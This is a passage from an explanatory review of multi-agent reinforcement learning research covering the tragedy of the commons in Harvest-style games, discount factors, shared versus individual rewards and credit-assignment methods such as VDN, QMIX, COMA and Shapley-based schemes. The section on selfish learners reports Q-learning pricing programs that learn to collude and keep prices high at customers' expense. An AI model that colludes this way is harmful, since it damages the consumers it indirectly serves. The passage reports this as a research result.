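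Exclusion also affected who ended up with the apples. Perolat and colleagues built walled maps on which all twelve agents had the beam. When regions had a single entrance, the first agent to learn to defend a region took most of the rewards for a long time. The others eventually caught up if all the regions were equally productive, but never did if one region was richer than the rest. Learning first gave no such advantage when regions had several entrances or no walls.

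Tagging then became a dilemma of its own. After 3,000 episodes, agents that tagged earned more than agents that didn't, however many of the others tagged. The equilibrium is therefore for every agent to tag, but average earnings were highest when seven agents did not.

### The same games with a common reward

A more direct way to test the effect of ownership is to change only who receives the reward, keeping the map and the number of agents fixed. Guo and colleagues do this for nine games in SocialJax, training agents either on their individual rewards or on a common reward, what the whole group earns.

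The agents learn by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which uses the most recent play to adjust a policy directly instead of estimating the value of every action. The table gives the average scores, which are comparable across a row but not between games.

| Game | What cooperating involves | Individual reward | Common reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest, open map | Leaving apples to regrow | 67 | 420 |
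| Harvest, rooms with one entrance | Leaving apples to regrow, or guarding a room | 71 | 338 |
| Harvest, rooms with two entrances | The same, but guarding takes two agents | 69 | 342 |
| Cleanup | Cleaning the river | 0 | 970 |
| Coins | Leaving the partner's coins alone | 39 | 164 |
| Gift Refinement | Giving away tokens, which triple in number | 105 | 505 |
| Coop Mining | Mining gold together instead of iron alone | 446 | 726 |
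| Mushrooms | Eating mushrooms that reward only the others | 232 | 398 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena | Collecting "cooperate" tokens before meeting others | 144 | 227 |

Agents scored higher with a common reward than with individual rewards in every game. On the open Harvest map, the score was more than six times as high. The seven agents on that map left about 24 apples standing with a common reward and about one with individual rewards. In Cleanup, agents with individual rewards cleaned about 9 river tiles and ate almost nothing, while agents with a common reward cleaned about 110.

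These results help with the question that the lone agent left open. Seven agents learning at the same time can learn restraint if each of them benefits from the regrowth, so the presence of other learners isn't enough to explain the tragedy. One possible objection is that the agents in the main comparison shared a single neural network, which might make it easier for them to act together. But Guo and colleagues also trained agents with separate networks and got nearly identical learning curves. (A common reward has difficulties of its own, and it doesn't always give the best result that agents can reach.)

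In Coins, rewarding each player only for the coins it takes is enough to cause the problem, even though the harm is immediate and no resource collapses. Each of the two players has a colour, and coins of both colours appear equally often. A player earns 1 for any coin it takes, but if the coin is the partner's colour, the partner immediately loses 2. If both players take every coin they see, they gain 1 for each coin and lose 2 for every second one, so their combined reward averages zero. The pair with individual rewards did somewhat better, with 39, but far worse than the pair with a common reward, which earned 164.

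Individual rewards did less harm in Coop Mining, which resembles Wolfpack. An agent mining iron by itself earns 1. Mining gold takes two to four agents digging within three steps of one another, and each earns 8. Agents with individual rewards still mined more than half as much gold as agents with a common reward, because every miner who helps is rewarded. In Gift Refinement, where the giver gets nothing unless someone gives in return, agents with individual rewards gave away almost no tokens.

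Even two agents can lose most of their reward this way. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) includes a two-agent version of Harvest. When both agents sometimes waited for apples to regrow and neither attacked, each earned about 0.3 per step. When both attacked and ate everything, each earned about 0.06, a fifth as much.

### Do agents still recover from the tragedy?

Newer experiments reproduce the collapse more easily than the recovery. In *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*, Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026) repeated the 2017 experiment with deep Q-networks and reported a single run in which agents overharvested and then gradually improved. When they trained agents with PPO, which they describe as closer to current practice, the agents became greedy and stayed that way, even with longer training or different settings.

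Caftory and colleagues suggest that PPO and deep Q-networks may produce different results because they learn from different data. PPO discards old experience, so once every agent is greedy, its training data contain only stripped orchards, while a deep Q-network still has older episodes stored. This is a reasonable guess, but they didn't test it directly.

It also can't be the whole explanation, because other deep Q-networks have failed to recover. *Gossip Agents* presents the three phases as the known pattern in Harvest, but its own agents with purely selfish rewards don't complete it. The experiment used ten of these agents, each with a beam that removes its target, and the results cover ten training runs. Apples per agent rose to about 67 early in training and then fell to about 50. The average step at which agents ate an apple moved from about 480 to 260. Training continued for more than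 5,000 episodes, well past the point where recovery began in the 2017 study, so too little training seems unlikely to explain the failure.

The Harvest scores from Guo and colleagues also suggest that agents don't reliably learn to exclude one another. If they did, individual rewards should work noticeably better on maps with rooms that an agent can defend, but rooms with one entrance raised the score only from 67 to 71. The beam in these games makes its target respawn, which may exclude it less effectively than a long absence would.

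Many later studies use the fining beam that Hughes and colleagues introduced. A fine doesn't remove agents from the orchard, so the orchard can't recover in the way Perolat and colleagues described, although agents could in principle still learn to deter one another. In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022) trained agents under this rule in Harvest and Cleanup. Selfish agents earned less as a group, and divided the rewards less equally, than agents that also valued fairness and the rewards of others.

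Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, also used fines and trained seven agents with PPO. Agents that learned only from their own rewards stripped the patches early. They earned half as much as agents that also gave weight to how the others were doing, which on average ate their apples four times later in the episode. All the agents in this comparison could see the whole map, so limited vision doesn't explain why the selfish ones overharvested.

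## Does making agents value the future more teach them to cooperate?

Raising the discount factor γ makes agents value future rewards more, and this sometimes teaches them to cooperate. It works best when an agent's greed lowers its own later rewards regardless of what the other agents do. When the only penalty for greed comes from how other agents react, a higher γ helps only if those agents have learned to react, which untrained agents haven't.

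### Experiments that change only the discount factor

Barfuss, Donges and Kurths (2019), in *Deterministic limit of temporal difference reinforcement learning for stochastic games*, tested whether making agents value the future more teaches them to cooperate. Their simulated agents gather unlimited experience before each update, which removes chance from learning and leaves only its average direction. Two agents play one of two Prisoner's Dilemmas, and their actions affect which of the two they play next. They can see which game they are in but have no memory of earlier rounds, and they start by cooperating half the time.

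With a high enough γ, these agents learned to cooperate, but they did not when the researchers had them play either game repeatedly on its own. As in the two-state game described earlier, agents without memory gain from patience only when their actions change the state.

In *Caring for the future can turn tragedy into comedy for long-term collective action under risk of collapse* (2020), Barfuss, Donges and colleagues modeled a group sharing a public good that can collapse. Each defector makes a collapse more likely, and after one, everyone gets a poor payoff until the resource recovers. If the collapse is severe and distant enough, the best strategy depends on γ. When γ is low, defecting is best whatever the others do. Raising γ can turn this into a coordination game, in which cooperating is best if enough others cooperate. It can also produce a "comedy" of the commons, in which cooperating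 is best whatever the others do.

In a comedy, mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium, so patience is enough to give every agent a reason to cooperate. But as groups get larger, the severity of the collapse has to grow roughly in proportion to the number of members for this to happen, and in some cases even agents that care a lot about the future face a tragedy.

The 2019 paper also includes a game whose result depends on how the agents start. Mutual cooperation earns each agent 3 or 4 points per round, depending on the state, but an agent that defects against a cooperator gets 10 while the cooperator gets 0. Two agents that take turns exploiting each other therefore average 5. The state changes with 90 percent probability when their actions differ, so they can use it to track whose turn it is. An agent that accepts 0 now will probably get 10 next round, which is worth more to a patient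 agent than to an impatient one.

When one agent started out slightly more cooperative than the other in each state (51 percent against 49), the learners always defected below a critical discount factor and took turns above it. When both started at exactly 50 percent, there was no critical value, and they never came close to taking turns. This second result probably has little to do with patience. Without randomness, two learners that start out identical stay identical, so they can't take on different roles. Real learners would soon start to behave differently by chance.

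Valuing the future more can also make agents more aggressive. Leibo and colleagues varied the discount factor γ in Gathering and found that agents with a higher γ used the beam more. A higher γ gives later rewards more weight, and an agent may increase those rewards through either attack or restraint. In Harvest, an agent can do both, since it can leave apples to regrow or knock out the agents that would eat them. It isn't obvious which of the two a higher γ would encourage more.

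### Can an agent be too patient?

Three Q-learning studies from 2026 vary the discount factor γ in large populations. In each, agents sit on a grid and play a Prisoner's Dilemma with their four neighbours, gaining reputation when they cooperate and losing it when they defect.

In Du, Li and colleagues (2026), *Shaping the learning signal in a combined Q-learning rule*, each agent's reward is a weighted average of its game payoff and its own reputation. At γ = 0.6, cooperators formed small clusters that defectors broke up. At 0.9, the clusters grew and joined, but at 1 they stopped growing and defection became more persistent. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning with reputation-based adaptive exploration promotes cooperation*, use a similar reward and also let agents explore more or less depending on how their reputation compares with their neighbours'. In Zhao, Zhang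 and colleagues (2026), *Emergence of cooperation*, the better the reputation of an agent's neighbours, the more its reward depends on their payoffs instead of its own.

| Study | Range of γ | Effect of raising γ |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 0.1 to 0.9 | Generally more cooperation |
| Zhao and colleagues | 0.02 to 0.98 | More cooperation, if agents learn slowly |
| Du and colleagues | Up to 1 | More cooperation at first, then much less very close to 1 |

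These results are compatible because the drop that Du and colleagues found occurs at discount factors very close to 1, and the other two studies did not test values that high.

Du and colleagues attribute the drop to expectations about the distant future, which they say obscure the immediate advantage of a good reputation. Slow learning may also contribute, because an agent that has barely begun to tell its two actions apart will not act on the difference, however much it values the future. When a Q-learner keeps repeating one action, each update closes a fraction α(1−γ) of the gap between its estimate and the correct value, where α is the learning rate. At α = 0.1, closing most of the gap takes on the order of 100 updates if γ is 0.9, and 10,000 if γ is 0.999. At γ = 1, the estimates never settle and keep rising as long as rewards are positive.

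Barfuss and colleagues found a similar drop in their turn-taking game for two of their three learning methods, and their equations suggest why. They scale returns by 1−γ to keep them comparable. As γ approaches 1, a single action's effect on the scaled return shrinks towards zero, while the pull towards random behaviour stays the same. The third method has no such pull in their model, and they report no drop for it. In theory, a patient agent has at least as much reason to cooperate as an impatient one, so the drop at extreme patience in both studies seems to come from how agents learn.

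Most of this evidence comes from agents whose rewards include more than their own game payoffs. Only Du and colleagues also vary γ with no weight on reputation, and they report that cooperation generally falls as that weight falls. When reputation does have weight in their model, and in the model of Li and colleagues, cooperating raises a score that keeps adding to the agent's reward in later rounds. The designers have thus built in a delayed reward for cooperation, and patient agents unsurprisingly respond to it. In the model of Zhao and colleagues, agents in reputable neighbourhoods are rewarded partly for how well their neighbours do.

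The study by Zhao and colleagues also shows that the outcome can depend heavily on starting conditions. With a payoff of 1 for mutual cooperation and 1.47 for defecting against a cooperator, some populations ended in complete defection and others reached about 80 percent cooperation, although they differed only in their random starting conditions.

### What a learner sees when its partner doesn't respond

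Many learning methods adjust an agent's policy in small steps, each in the direction that raises its return. This direction is called the gradient. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used earlier (R = 3, P = 1, S = 0, T = 4), it is easy to calculate. If the agent cooperates with probability p and its partner with probability q, the agent's average reward per round is

1 − p + 3q

An independent learner treats its partner's probability of cooperating, q, as fixed. Raising its own probability of cooperating, p, then lowers its reward by the same amount whatever q is, so the gradient always favors defection. A higher discount factor γ makes this loss larger. Over an endless game the return is (1 − p + 3q)/(1−γ), so switching from constant defection to constant cooperation lowers the return by 1 point at γ = 0 and by 100 points at γ = 0.99.

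If the two agents changed together, p and q would be equal and the reward would be 1 + 2p, so both would gain by cooperating more. The independent learner misses this because it leaves out the effect of its behaviour on its partner's. (Learning-aware agents try to put this effect back.)

Now suppose the partner does respond, so that when the agent cooperates, the probability that its partner cooperates in the next round rises by ρ (rho). By cooperating once, the agent loses 1 point now and gains 3ρ points on average a round later, so its return changes by 3γρ − 1.

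| Partner's response (ρ) | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignores the agent) | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 0.2 | −0.70 | −0.46 | −0.41 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | +0.35 | +0.49 |
| 1 (copies the agent's last move) | +0.50 | +1.70 | +1.97 |

In the top row, γ makes no difference. In the second row, the partner responds too weakly for any discount factor to make cooperation worthwhile. A patient agent gains from cooperating only if its partner's ρ is above about one third. Untrained agents act roughly at random, so their ρ is close to zero and both first learn to defect. Once both always defect, neither sees the other reward cooperation unless one of them explores.

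### Moving partners and noisy returns

Even a partner whose responses make cooperation worthwhile may stop responding that way, because it is also learning and its policy can change. Researchers call this problem non-stationarity. An agent that stores past experience, as deep Q-networks do, keeps learning from games against earlier versions of its partners. A long horizon makes the problem worse because the agent must predict its partners' behavior much further ahead.

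Long returns are also noisy. Suppose the partner copies the agent's last move, and the agent, early in training, picks each action by tossing a coin. Cooperating once raises the agent's return by 1.70 at γ = 0.9 and by 1.97 at γ = 0.99. But its later coin tosses also change the return, with a standard deviation of about 1.8 at γ = 0.9 and 6.9 at γ = 0.99. An agent that judged its actions by complete returns would need more than ten times as many trials to detect the benefit at γ = 0.99 as at γ = 0.9. Q-learning avoids some of this noise by using its own estimates of later rewards instead of the actual rewards, but early in training those estimates are mostly wrong.

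Noise can also help, and it explains how the Q-learners of Geng and colleagues escaped defection. Each agent learned from batches of recent experience, and a small batch can make cooperation look better than it is for long enough that both agents try it. All these simulations used γ = 0.999, far above the thresholds the researchers had derived, so they don't test the effect of varying γ.

The researchers tested this in a one-off Stag Hunt, where both mutual cooperation and mutual defection are equilibria. Agents escaped defection faster with smaller batches and stayed stuck there with large ones. For the payoffs and learning rate used, the researchers' approximate formula implies that adding ten experiences to a batch makes escape about 500 times rarer. The discount factor doesn't appear in the formula, and in this game it has no effect on how long agents stay trapped.

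### How exploration breaks agreements

Agents need to explore to discover cooperation, but every exploratory defection can disrupt the cooperation they already have. Win-stay, lose-shift recovers quickly from errors, but the formulas of Geng and colleagues imply that, in the Prisoner's Dilemma above, no discount factor can keep it stable once agents act at random in more than about 23 percent of rounds, because too many of the expected rewards from cooperating then fail to arrive.

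Li and colleagues found that a little exploration slightly increased cooperation in their grid populations, apparently by helping agents correct early mistakes. Moderate exploration sharply reduced cooperation because random defections disrupted groups of cooperators. At very high rates, cooperation rose back towards 50 percent, but only because the agents were choosing at random.

In deep learning, exploration can harm cooperation even after the exploration ends. Weng and Lee (2026), in *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained 900 agents on a grid, all controlled by one deep Q-network. Sharing a network is a common way to save computation, and it lets every agent learn from everyone's experience. Each agent saw only its own last action and those of its four neighbours. After training, they switched learning off and measured cooperation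 with a fixed amount of randomness, so differences between runs reflect what the network had learned.

The more the agents had explored during training, the less they cooperated afterwards, and cooperation collapsed most where the payoffs most favoured defection. The network settled into a stable policy with little cooperation. Its activity patterns for cooperation and defection had become hard to tell apart, and its estimated values for the two actions had moved closer together.

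Weng and Lee attribute the collapse to the shared network, which has to serve agents in very different situations without information about how far training has progressed or how much the agents are exploring. Two of their experiments support this. Randomly splitting the agents into ten groups, each with its own network, consistently reduced the collapse. Giving the agents the missing information delayed the collapse and, in some settings, partly reversed it. Neither change altered the payoffs, so incentives alone can't fully explain the collapse.

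Cooperation also depended on how the agents were connected. Agents on a grid could support their neighbors, but when the researchers connected them at random, the settings that had allowed cooperation no longer did. Sharing a neural network does not always hurt. In SocialJax, agents with a common reward learned almost identically with shared and separate networks, though that study used a different learning method.

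### Selfish learners that do cooperate

Despite these obstacles, selfish Q-learners sometimes cooperate very well. In the best-known case, from economics, the cooperation comes at customers' expense. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial intelligence, algorithmic pricing, and collusion*, had Q-learning programs set prices for competing firms in a simulated market. Each program was designed to increase only its own firm's profit. It had access to the previous round's prices but couldn't communicate with its rivals and wasn't instructed to collude.

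The main experiments used two firms and a discount factor of 0.95. The programs learned to charge well above the competitive price, and in a representative setting they earned about 85 percent of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have made. That figure fell to 64 percent with three firms and 56 percent with four.

The researchers then checked how the programs kept prices high. After training, they forced one program to cut its price. The other cut its price too, and both gradually raised their prices again over the next few rounds. The program that cut first lost more from this response than it had gained from the cut. This kind of threat makes cooperation an equilibrium in a repeated game, and two independent learners had found it by trial and error. Patience also mattered, since the extra profit shrank when the researchers lowered the discount factor.

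These programs had some advantages over agents in an orchard. They saw every price exactly, and a price war did no permanent damage. Exploration also fell almost to zero during training, so random price cuts didn't keep disrupting the arrangement. Even so, learning typically took hundreds of thousands of rounds.

Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2025) prove that something similar can happen in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* gives conditions under which agents that begin by always defecting learn win-stay, lose-shift. The payoffs depend on a number g between 1 and 2. Mutual cooperation pays 2g, mutual defection pays 2, and when only one player cooperates, it gets g and the defector gets 2 + g. At g = 1.8, these payoffs are 3.6, 2, 1.8 and 3.8, so the temptation to defect is small. With γ = 0.6, learning goes as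 follows:

1. Both agents always defect. Their estimate for defecting after mutual defection falls towards 5, which is what 2 points per round forever is worth at this discount factor.
2. If their initial estimate for cooperating in that situation is above 5, cooperation eventually looks better, and both agents switch at the same moment.
3. They now cooperate after mutual defection but still defect after mutual cooperation, so they alternate between the two. The estimate for defecting after mutual cooperation falls towards 6.5.
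4. If their initial estimate for cooperating there is above 6.5, they switch again. They now cooperate in every round, which is worth 9.

The proof requires agents to start out optimistic about actions they haven't tried and to explore little. It also relies heavily on self-play, in which a single table of estimates controls both players. The players therefore always switch actions together, and neither is left cooperating with a defector. Two agents with separate tables have no such guarantee. The proof therefore shows that selfish learners can escape mutual defection, but not that independent agents usually will.

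### Cooperation without any regard for the future

Some learners cooperate even when they have no reason to. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and spontaneous collusion*, describe how this can happen even at γ = 0, with agents that can't remember the last round and so can't punish each other. They call the mechanism spontaneous coupling because the two agents' estimates begin to rise and fall together.

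Suppose two such agents are cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 3, 1, 0 and 4, and each has learned that cooperating yields 3. Occasionally one of them tries defecting and gets 4, so its estimate for defecting rises. Once that estimate passes 3, the agent defects regularly. If the other agent reaches the same point at about the same time, both get 1. Their estimates for defecting then drop quickly because they defect in nearly every round, while their estimates for cooperating stay near 3 because they rarely cooperate. Cooperation soon has the higher estimate again, and both return to it.

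Each agent misjudges the two actions because it has mostly cooperated when its partner cooperated and defected when its partner defected. In those rounds, cooperating earns 3 points and defecting earns 1. Defecting would earn one point more than cooperating whatever the partner does, but the agent rarely experiences the rounds that would show this, in which one agent cooperates and the other defects.

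This is the biased cooperation that Geng and colleagues found at exploration rates (ε) below 1 − √(c/b). In this Prisoner's Dilemma, the benefit b is 3 and the cost c is 1, so the limit is about 0.42. The condition doesn't include the discount factor, which is why even completely myopic agents can cooperate. Their formula also gives the share of time that cooperation looks like the better action. Adding in the random actions gives the overall rate of cooperation.

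| Exploration rate (ε) | Cooperation looks better | Agents cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 97% of the time | 92% |
| 0.3 | 85% | 74% |
| 0.4 | 67% | 60% |
| Above 0.42 | The effect disappears | Only when exploring |

More exploration removes the effect because it supplies the missing cases. Agents that frequently act at random will often defect against a cooperator and get 4, or cooperate with a defector and get 0. They also update both estimates at more similar speeds, so neither stays out of date for long. At exploration rates above the limit, the agents learn that defecting brings a higher reward, and mutual defection is the only outcome left.

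Many experiments finish training with exploration rates of 0.1 or less, well within the range where this can happen. A high cooperation rate in a small game could therefore come from a threat that works or from two learners making the same mistake. The forced price cut used by Calvano and colleagues is a good way to tell these two causes apart, because agents without memory can't respond to a particular defection once learning has stopped, and the pricing programs did respond.

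## What does one shared team reward fix, and what new problem does it create?

The simplest way to stop agents from competing for rewards is to give every agent the group's total. In the earlier choice between one apple now and three later, this makes waiting worth 3γᵈ to each agent, however many harvesters there are. At γ = 0.99, an agent in a group of five should wait up to 109 steps, just as a lone agent would. In SocialJax, changing only who receives the reward raised scores in all nine games.

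But a shared reward doesn't show which agents earned it. An agent gets the same reward whether it did something useful or stood still while others collected apples. Working out which agent caused a shared result is called the agent credit assignment problem.

### Noisy rewards and lazy agents

Suppose each agent in a team tosses a coin to choose between a good action, which adds 1 to the team's total, and a bad action, which adds nothing. An agent that sees only its own contribution can tell the two actions apart after trying each once. If it sees only the total, its teammates' random choices also change the number it sees. To measure the 1-point difference with a standard error of half a point, it has to try each action 2 times in a team of two, 18 times in a team of ten and 198 times in a team of a hundred.

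In *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) describe how agents that learn independently from a team reward receive spurious rewards. When a teammate scores out of view, an agent's learning rule credits whatever that agent was doing at the time.

If a single central learner controls all the agents, one of them may become "lazy". For example, in a two-player football team rewarded for its goals, one player may become the better scorer. The team then usually does worse when the weaker player shoots than when that player leaves the ball to its teammate. The weaker player therefore learns not to shoot, and without practice it never improves.

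A lazy agent would get more reward if it learned to score, so it has the right incentive and isn't exploiting its teammate. But its early attempts lower the team's reward, so training makes further attempts less likely.

### Rewarding each agent for the difference it makes

One remedy is to compare the group's result with what it would have been without the agent. If G is the group's total, agent i's difference reward is

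Dᵢ = G(all) − G(all without i)

Suppose n harvesters share a field and each earns 10 − n, while an agent that stays out earns nothing. The group's total is n(10 − n). When the nth harvester joins, the total changes by

n(10 − n) − (n − 1)(11 − n) = 11 − 2n

| Harvesters (n) | Each earns | Group total | Difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 3 | 7 | 21 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 1 |
| 6 | 4 | 24 | −1 |
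| 8 | 2 | 16 | −5 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | −7 |

Selfish agents keep entering as long as they earn something, so nine of them enter and earn 9 in total, the same as one harvester would earn alone. The total peaks at 25 with five harvesters. A sixth would earn 4 but reduce each of the other five harvesters' earnings by 1, so its difference reward is −1 and it should stay out.

A shared total would also discourage the sixth harvester, since the total falls from 25 to 24, but the difference reward is easier to learn from. Suppose two other agents harvest on quiet days and four on busy days. If one more agent joins, the total rises from 16 to 21 on a quiet day and from 24 to 25 on a busy one. An agent that happens to join on a quiet day and stay out on a busy one receives 21 for joining and 24 for staying out, so it wrongly learns that staying out is better. Its difference reward for joining is 5 or 1,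 always better than the 0 it gets for staying out.

David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer developed this idea in the 1990s. In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (1999), they call one version "wonderful life utility", after the film in which a man sees what his town would be like if he had never been born. *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* separates two properties that a good individual reward needs. It should be aligned, meaning that whatever raises the agent's reward also raises the group's, and learnable, meaning that the agent's own actions affect it strongly compared with everyone else's. A team reward is perfectly aligned but hard to learn from, especially in large groups.

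Difference rewards are always aligned with the group's total because the amount subtracted doesn't depend on the agent's action. If the other agents' actions stay the same, a change in the agent's action changes its difference reward and the group's total by the same amount. The subtraction also removes some of the noise from other agents' activity, as *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* explains.

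The calculation can be expensive. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, point out that it usually requires a simulator, with a separate simulation for each agent. The designer also has to decide what "without the agent" means, typically by choosing a default action such as standing still, and the right default isn't always obvious. (Researchers have also combined difference rewards with potential-based shaping, which adds bonuses for reaching promising states.)

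A difference reward calculated separately at each step of Harvest is almost identical to the selfish reward that led to the tragedy. An agent that eats an apple raises the group's total for that step by 1, so its difference reward is +1. Eating the last apple in a patch counts as a loss only if the comparison covers the group's whole return, so that it counts the apples that would have grown there later.

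### VDN, QMIX and COMA

Three methods from 2017 and 2018 learn to assign credit from experience, without extra simulations. All three train the agents together, using information that no single agent has, and then let each agent act on what it can see.

Value-decomposition networks (VDN), the method of Sunehag and colleagues, give each agent its own estimate, Qᵢ, which depends only on that agent's observations and actions. The team's value is the sum:

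Q_total = Q₁ + Q₂ + … + Q_N

Training works as follows:

1. Each agent's network produces an estimate for the action it took.
2. The method adds the estimates and compares the sum with the team's reward plus the discounted value of what comes next.
3. It adjusts all the networks to reduce the error. Over many situations, an agent's estimate rises for actions that tend to go with better team results.
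4. When acting, each agent picks the action with its own highest estimate. This also maximises the sum, so the agents don't need to consult one another.

In Checkers, one of the test games, one player earns the team 10 points for each apple it eats and loses 10 for each lemon, while its partner earns or loses only 1. The partner should therefore clear the lemons and leave the apples for the first player. Across the paper's games, agents trained with value decomposition did better than independent learners and a central controller.

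A sum of the agents' individual values can't represent the value of actions that are useful only in combination. *QMIX* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2018) shows this with a game in which one agent first chooses which of two smaller games the pair plays. The first always gives a reward of 7. In the second, each agent picks A or B, and they get 8 only if both pick B.

| Choices in the second game | True reward | Closest possible sum | Value VDN learned |
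|---|---|---|---|
| Both pick A | 0 | −1.5 | −1.87 |
| One picks A, the other B | 1 | 2.5 | About 2.3 |
| Both pick B | 8 | 6.5 | 6.51 |

VDN's estimate for the best outcome of the second game is 6.51. Because this is less than the reward of 7 in the first game, the agents choose the first game and miss the reward of 8 available in the second.

QMIX replaces the sum with a neural network that combines the agents' estimates. The network's weights can change with the full state of the game but can't be negative, so raising one agent's estimate never lowers the team's value:

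∂Q_total/∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every agent i

This condition is enough to ensure that when each agent picks its highest-valued action, the team's combined action has the highest estimated value. In the example, QMIX learned the correct value of 8 and chose the second game. It also outperformed VDN and independent learners in battles in the video game StarCraft II.

QMIX still can't fully represent cases in which an agent's best action depends on what the others do at the same moment. For example, if two agents earn a reward only by going to different apple patches, the better patch for each depends on where the other goes. Cleanup may be partly like this, since another cleaner is useful only if too few agents are already cleaning.

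Foerster and colleagues' method, COMA (counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients), uses a network called a critic during training to estimate the team's return from the full state and every agent's actions. For each agent, COMA holds the other agents' actions fixed and compares this estimate with the average estimate over all the actions the agent could have taken, weighted by how likely the agent was to take each one.

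Suppose the critic estimates that the team's return will be 12 if an agent waits and 10 if it eats, and the agent currently waits a quarter of the time. The weighted average is 10.5, and subtracting it gives waiting a score of +1.5 and eating a score of −0.5. Since the critic estimates returns rather than immediate rewards, these scores can include the later cost of eating the last apple, but the critic has to learn that cost first, and the scores are only as accurate as its estimates.

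Foerster and colleagues tested COMA in StarCraft battles, where every unit received the same reward for damage, kills and victory. With five marines, COMA won 81 percent of battles on average. A version with a similar critic but no counterfactual comparison won 71 percent, and independent learners won 63 percent at best. But credit wasn't the only difficulty. With two dragoons and three zealots, COMA beat the other learning methods but won only 47 percent of battles, while a simple hand-written rule won 63 percent. The researchers found that exploration was the main obstacle to larger teams.

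VDN assumes that the team's value is the sum of the agents' individual values. QMIX assumes that the team's value never falls when one agent's estimate rises, and COMA assumes that a critic can learn the value of joint actions. All three also assume that the agents share one reward function. They divide the credit for reaching a common goal, so someone has to give the agents that goal first.

### Credit in teams of language models

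The problem has returned with teams of language models, in which several models, or several copies of one, work on a question and often receive a single score for the final answer. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) introduces SHARP, a method for teams in which a planner divides a question into subtasks and workers solve them with tools such as web search. SHARP bases each agent's credit on the Shapley value, a measure from game theory that averages an agent's contribution over every order in which the team could have formed.

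Suppose two agents earn 1 each if they work alone and 8 together. Whichever joins first adds 1 and whichever joins second adds 7, so averaging over both orders gives each agent a Shapley value of 4. These values add up to the team's 8, while the difference rewards would be 7 each, or 14 in total.

Exact Shapley values require a result for every possible subteam, and ten agents have 1,024 of them. To avoid this, SHARP masks one worker's contribution to a finished run and checks whether the final answer is correct without it. The worker's credit is 1 if the answer is correct only with its contribution, −1 if it is correct only without it, and 0 if the contribution makes no difference. This is in effect a difference reward. The planner gets credit based on the average of its workers' positive contributions, and all agents also receive rewards for a correct final answer and valid tool use.

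With an 8-billion-parameter model, SHARP averaged 32.56 on four question-answering benchmarks, compared with 30.81 for the best competing method that gave every agent the same reward. SHARP's extra reward for tool use may explain part of that gap, so comparing versions of SHARP gives better evidence that individual credit helps. On the benchmark MuSiQue, SHARP scored 47.60 with individual credit for the planner alone, 48.00 with credit for the workers alone and 50.76 with both.

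The share of worker calls that made the result worse fell from 5.48 to 4.40 percent, and the share that helped rose from 11.03 to 12.96 percent. Most calls therefore made no difference to whether the answer was correct. They may have been redundant, but masking one worker at a time also gives no credit to two workers who find the same essential fact.

*COSAC* (Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) studies teams whose members act in a fixed order, each seeing the earlier members' work. The method first fits a simple model of how each agent's action contributes to the team's reward. It then samples other actions the agent could have taken and the later agents' likely responses, and scores them with the fitted model. This requires extra computation but no extra rewards from the environment.

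In simulated teams where the researchers could calculate the exact credit, COSAC's error with 16 agents was about one-thirtieth of MA-GRPO's, which gives every agent the team reward. The table shows how much reward each method lost during learning compared with the best possible, on a normalised scale.

| Agents | Shared credit (MA-GRPO) | Individual credit (COSAC) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.116 | 0.125 |
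| 4 | 0.116 | 0.115 |
| 6 | 0.119 | 0.107 |
| 10 | 0.125 | 0.102 |

Individual credit didn't help a pair of agents, but its advantage grew with the size of the team, as the coin-toss example would suggest.

COSAC's basic model is a sum, like VDN's, and has the same weakness. In a game where the reward depended entirely on how two agents' actions combined, the basic model's inaccurate individual credit led to a higher loss (0.144) than shared credit did (0.104). Adding terms for pairs of actions reduced COSAC's loss to 0.084.

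The results with language models are positive but less certain. When four small models answered science questions and were rewarded for agreeing on the correct answer, they lost 17 percent less reward during training with COSAC than with the best alternative. On programming tasks, a team of four lost 61 percent less with COSAC than with shared credit, but one of the ten tasks accounted for 81 percent of the gain in average reward. Without that task, the team lost 24 percent less. The two methods reached the same final reward in 22 of 30 runs, so individual credit mostly helped the teams learn faster.

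### One key and two doors

Even agents with a strong common interest can fail to learn to do a simple favour if nobody sees it. In *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2025, published 2026), Malenfant and Richards place two agents on a small grid with one key and two locked doors. Each agent sees only the nine squares around it. An agent earns 0.5 for opening its own door, and each agent earns another 1.0 if both doors are open.

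The first agent has to find the key, open its door and then drop the key for its partner. It loses nothing by dropping the key then, and would lose the larger reward by keeping it, so the task contains no social dilemma. However, an agent that finds the key on the floor can't tell whether its partner has already used it or nobody has touched it. The researchers call the dropped key a "hidden gift".

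They tested nine methods, including VDN, QMIX, COMA, several versions of PPO and a plain policy-gradient method, which makes actions more likely when they lead to higher returns. All the agents had some memory of earlier steps. After training, agents using any of the nine methods opened both doors less often than agents acting at random. Agents trained with VDN, QMIX and COMA almost stopped dropping the key, and their individual rewards collapsed too.

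Malenfant and Richards suggest that these methods suffered because they combine the agents' learning signals. If neither agent passes on the key, one earns nothing, and its results can outweigh what the other has learned. An agent that drops the key before opening its own door also loses a reward, which may teach it not to drop the key at all.

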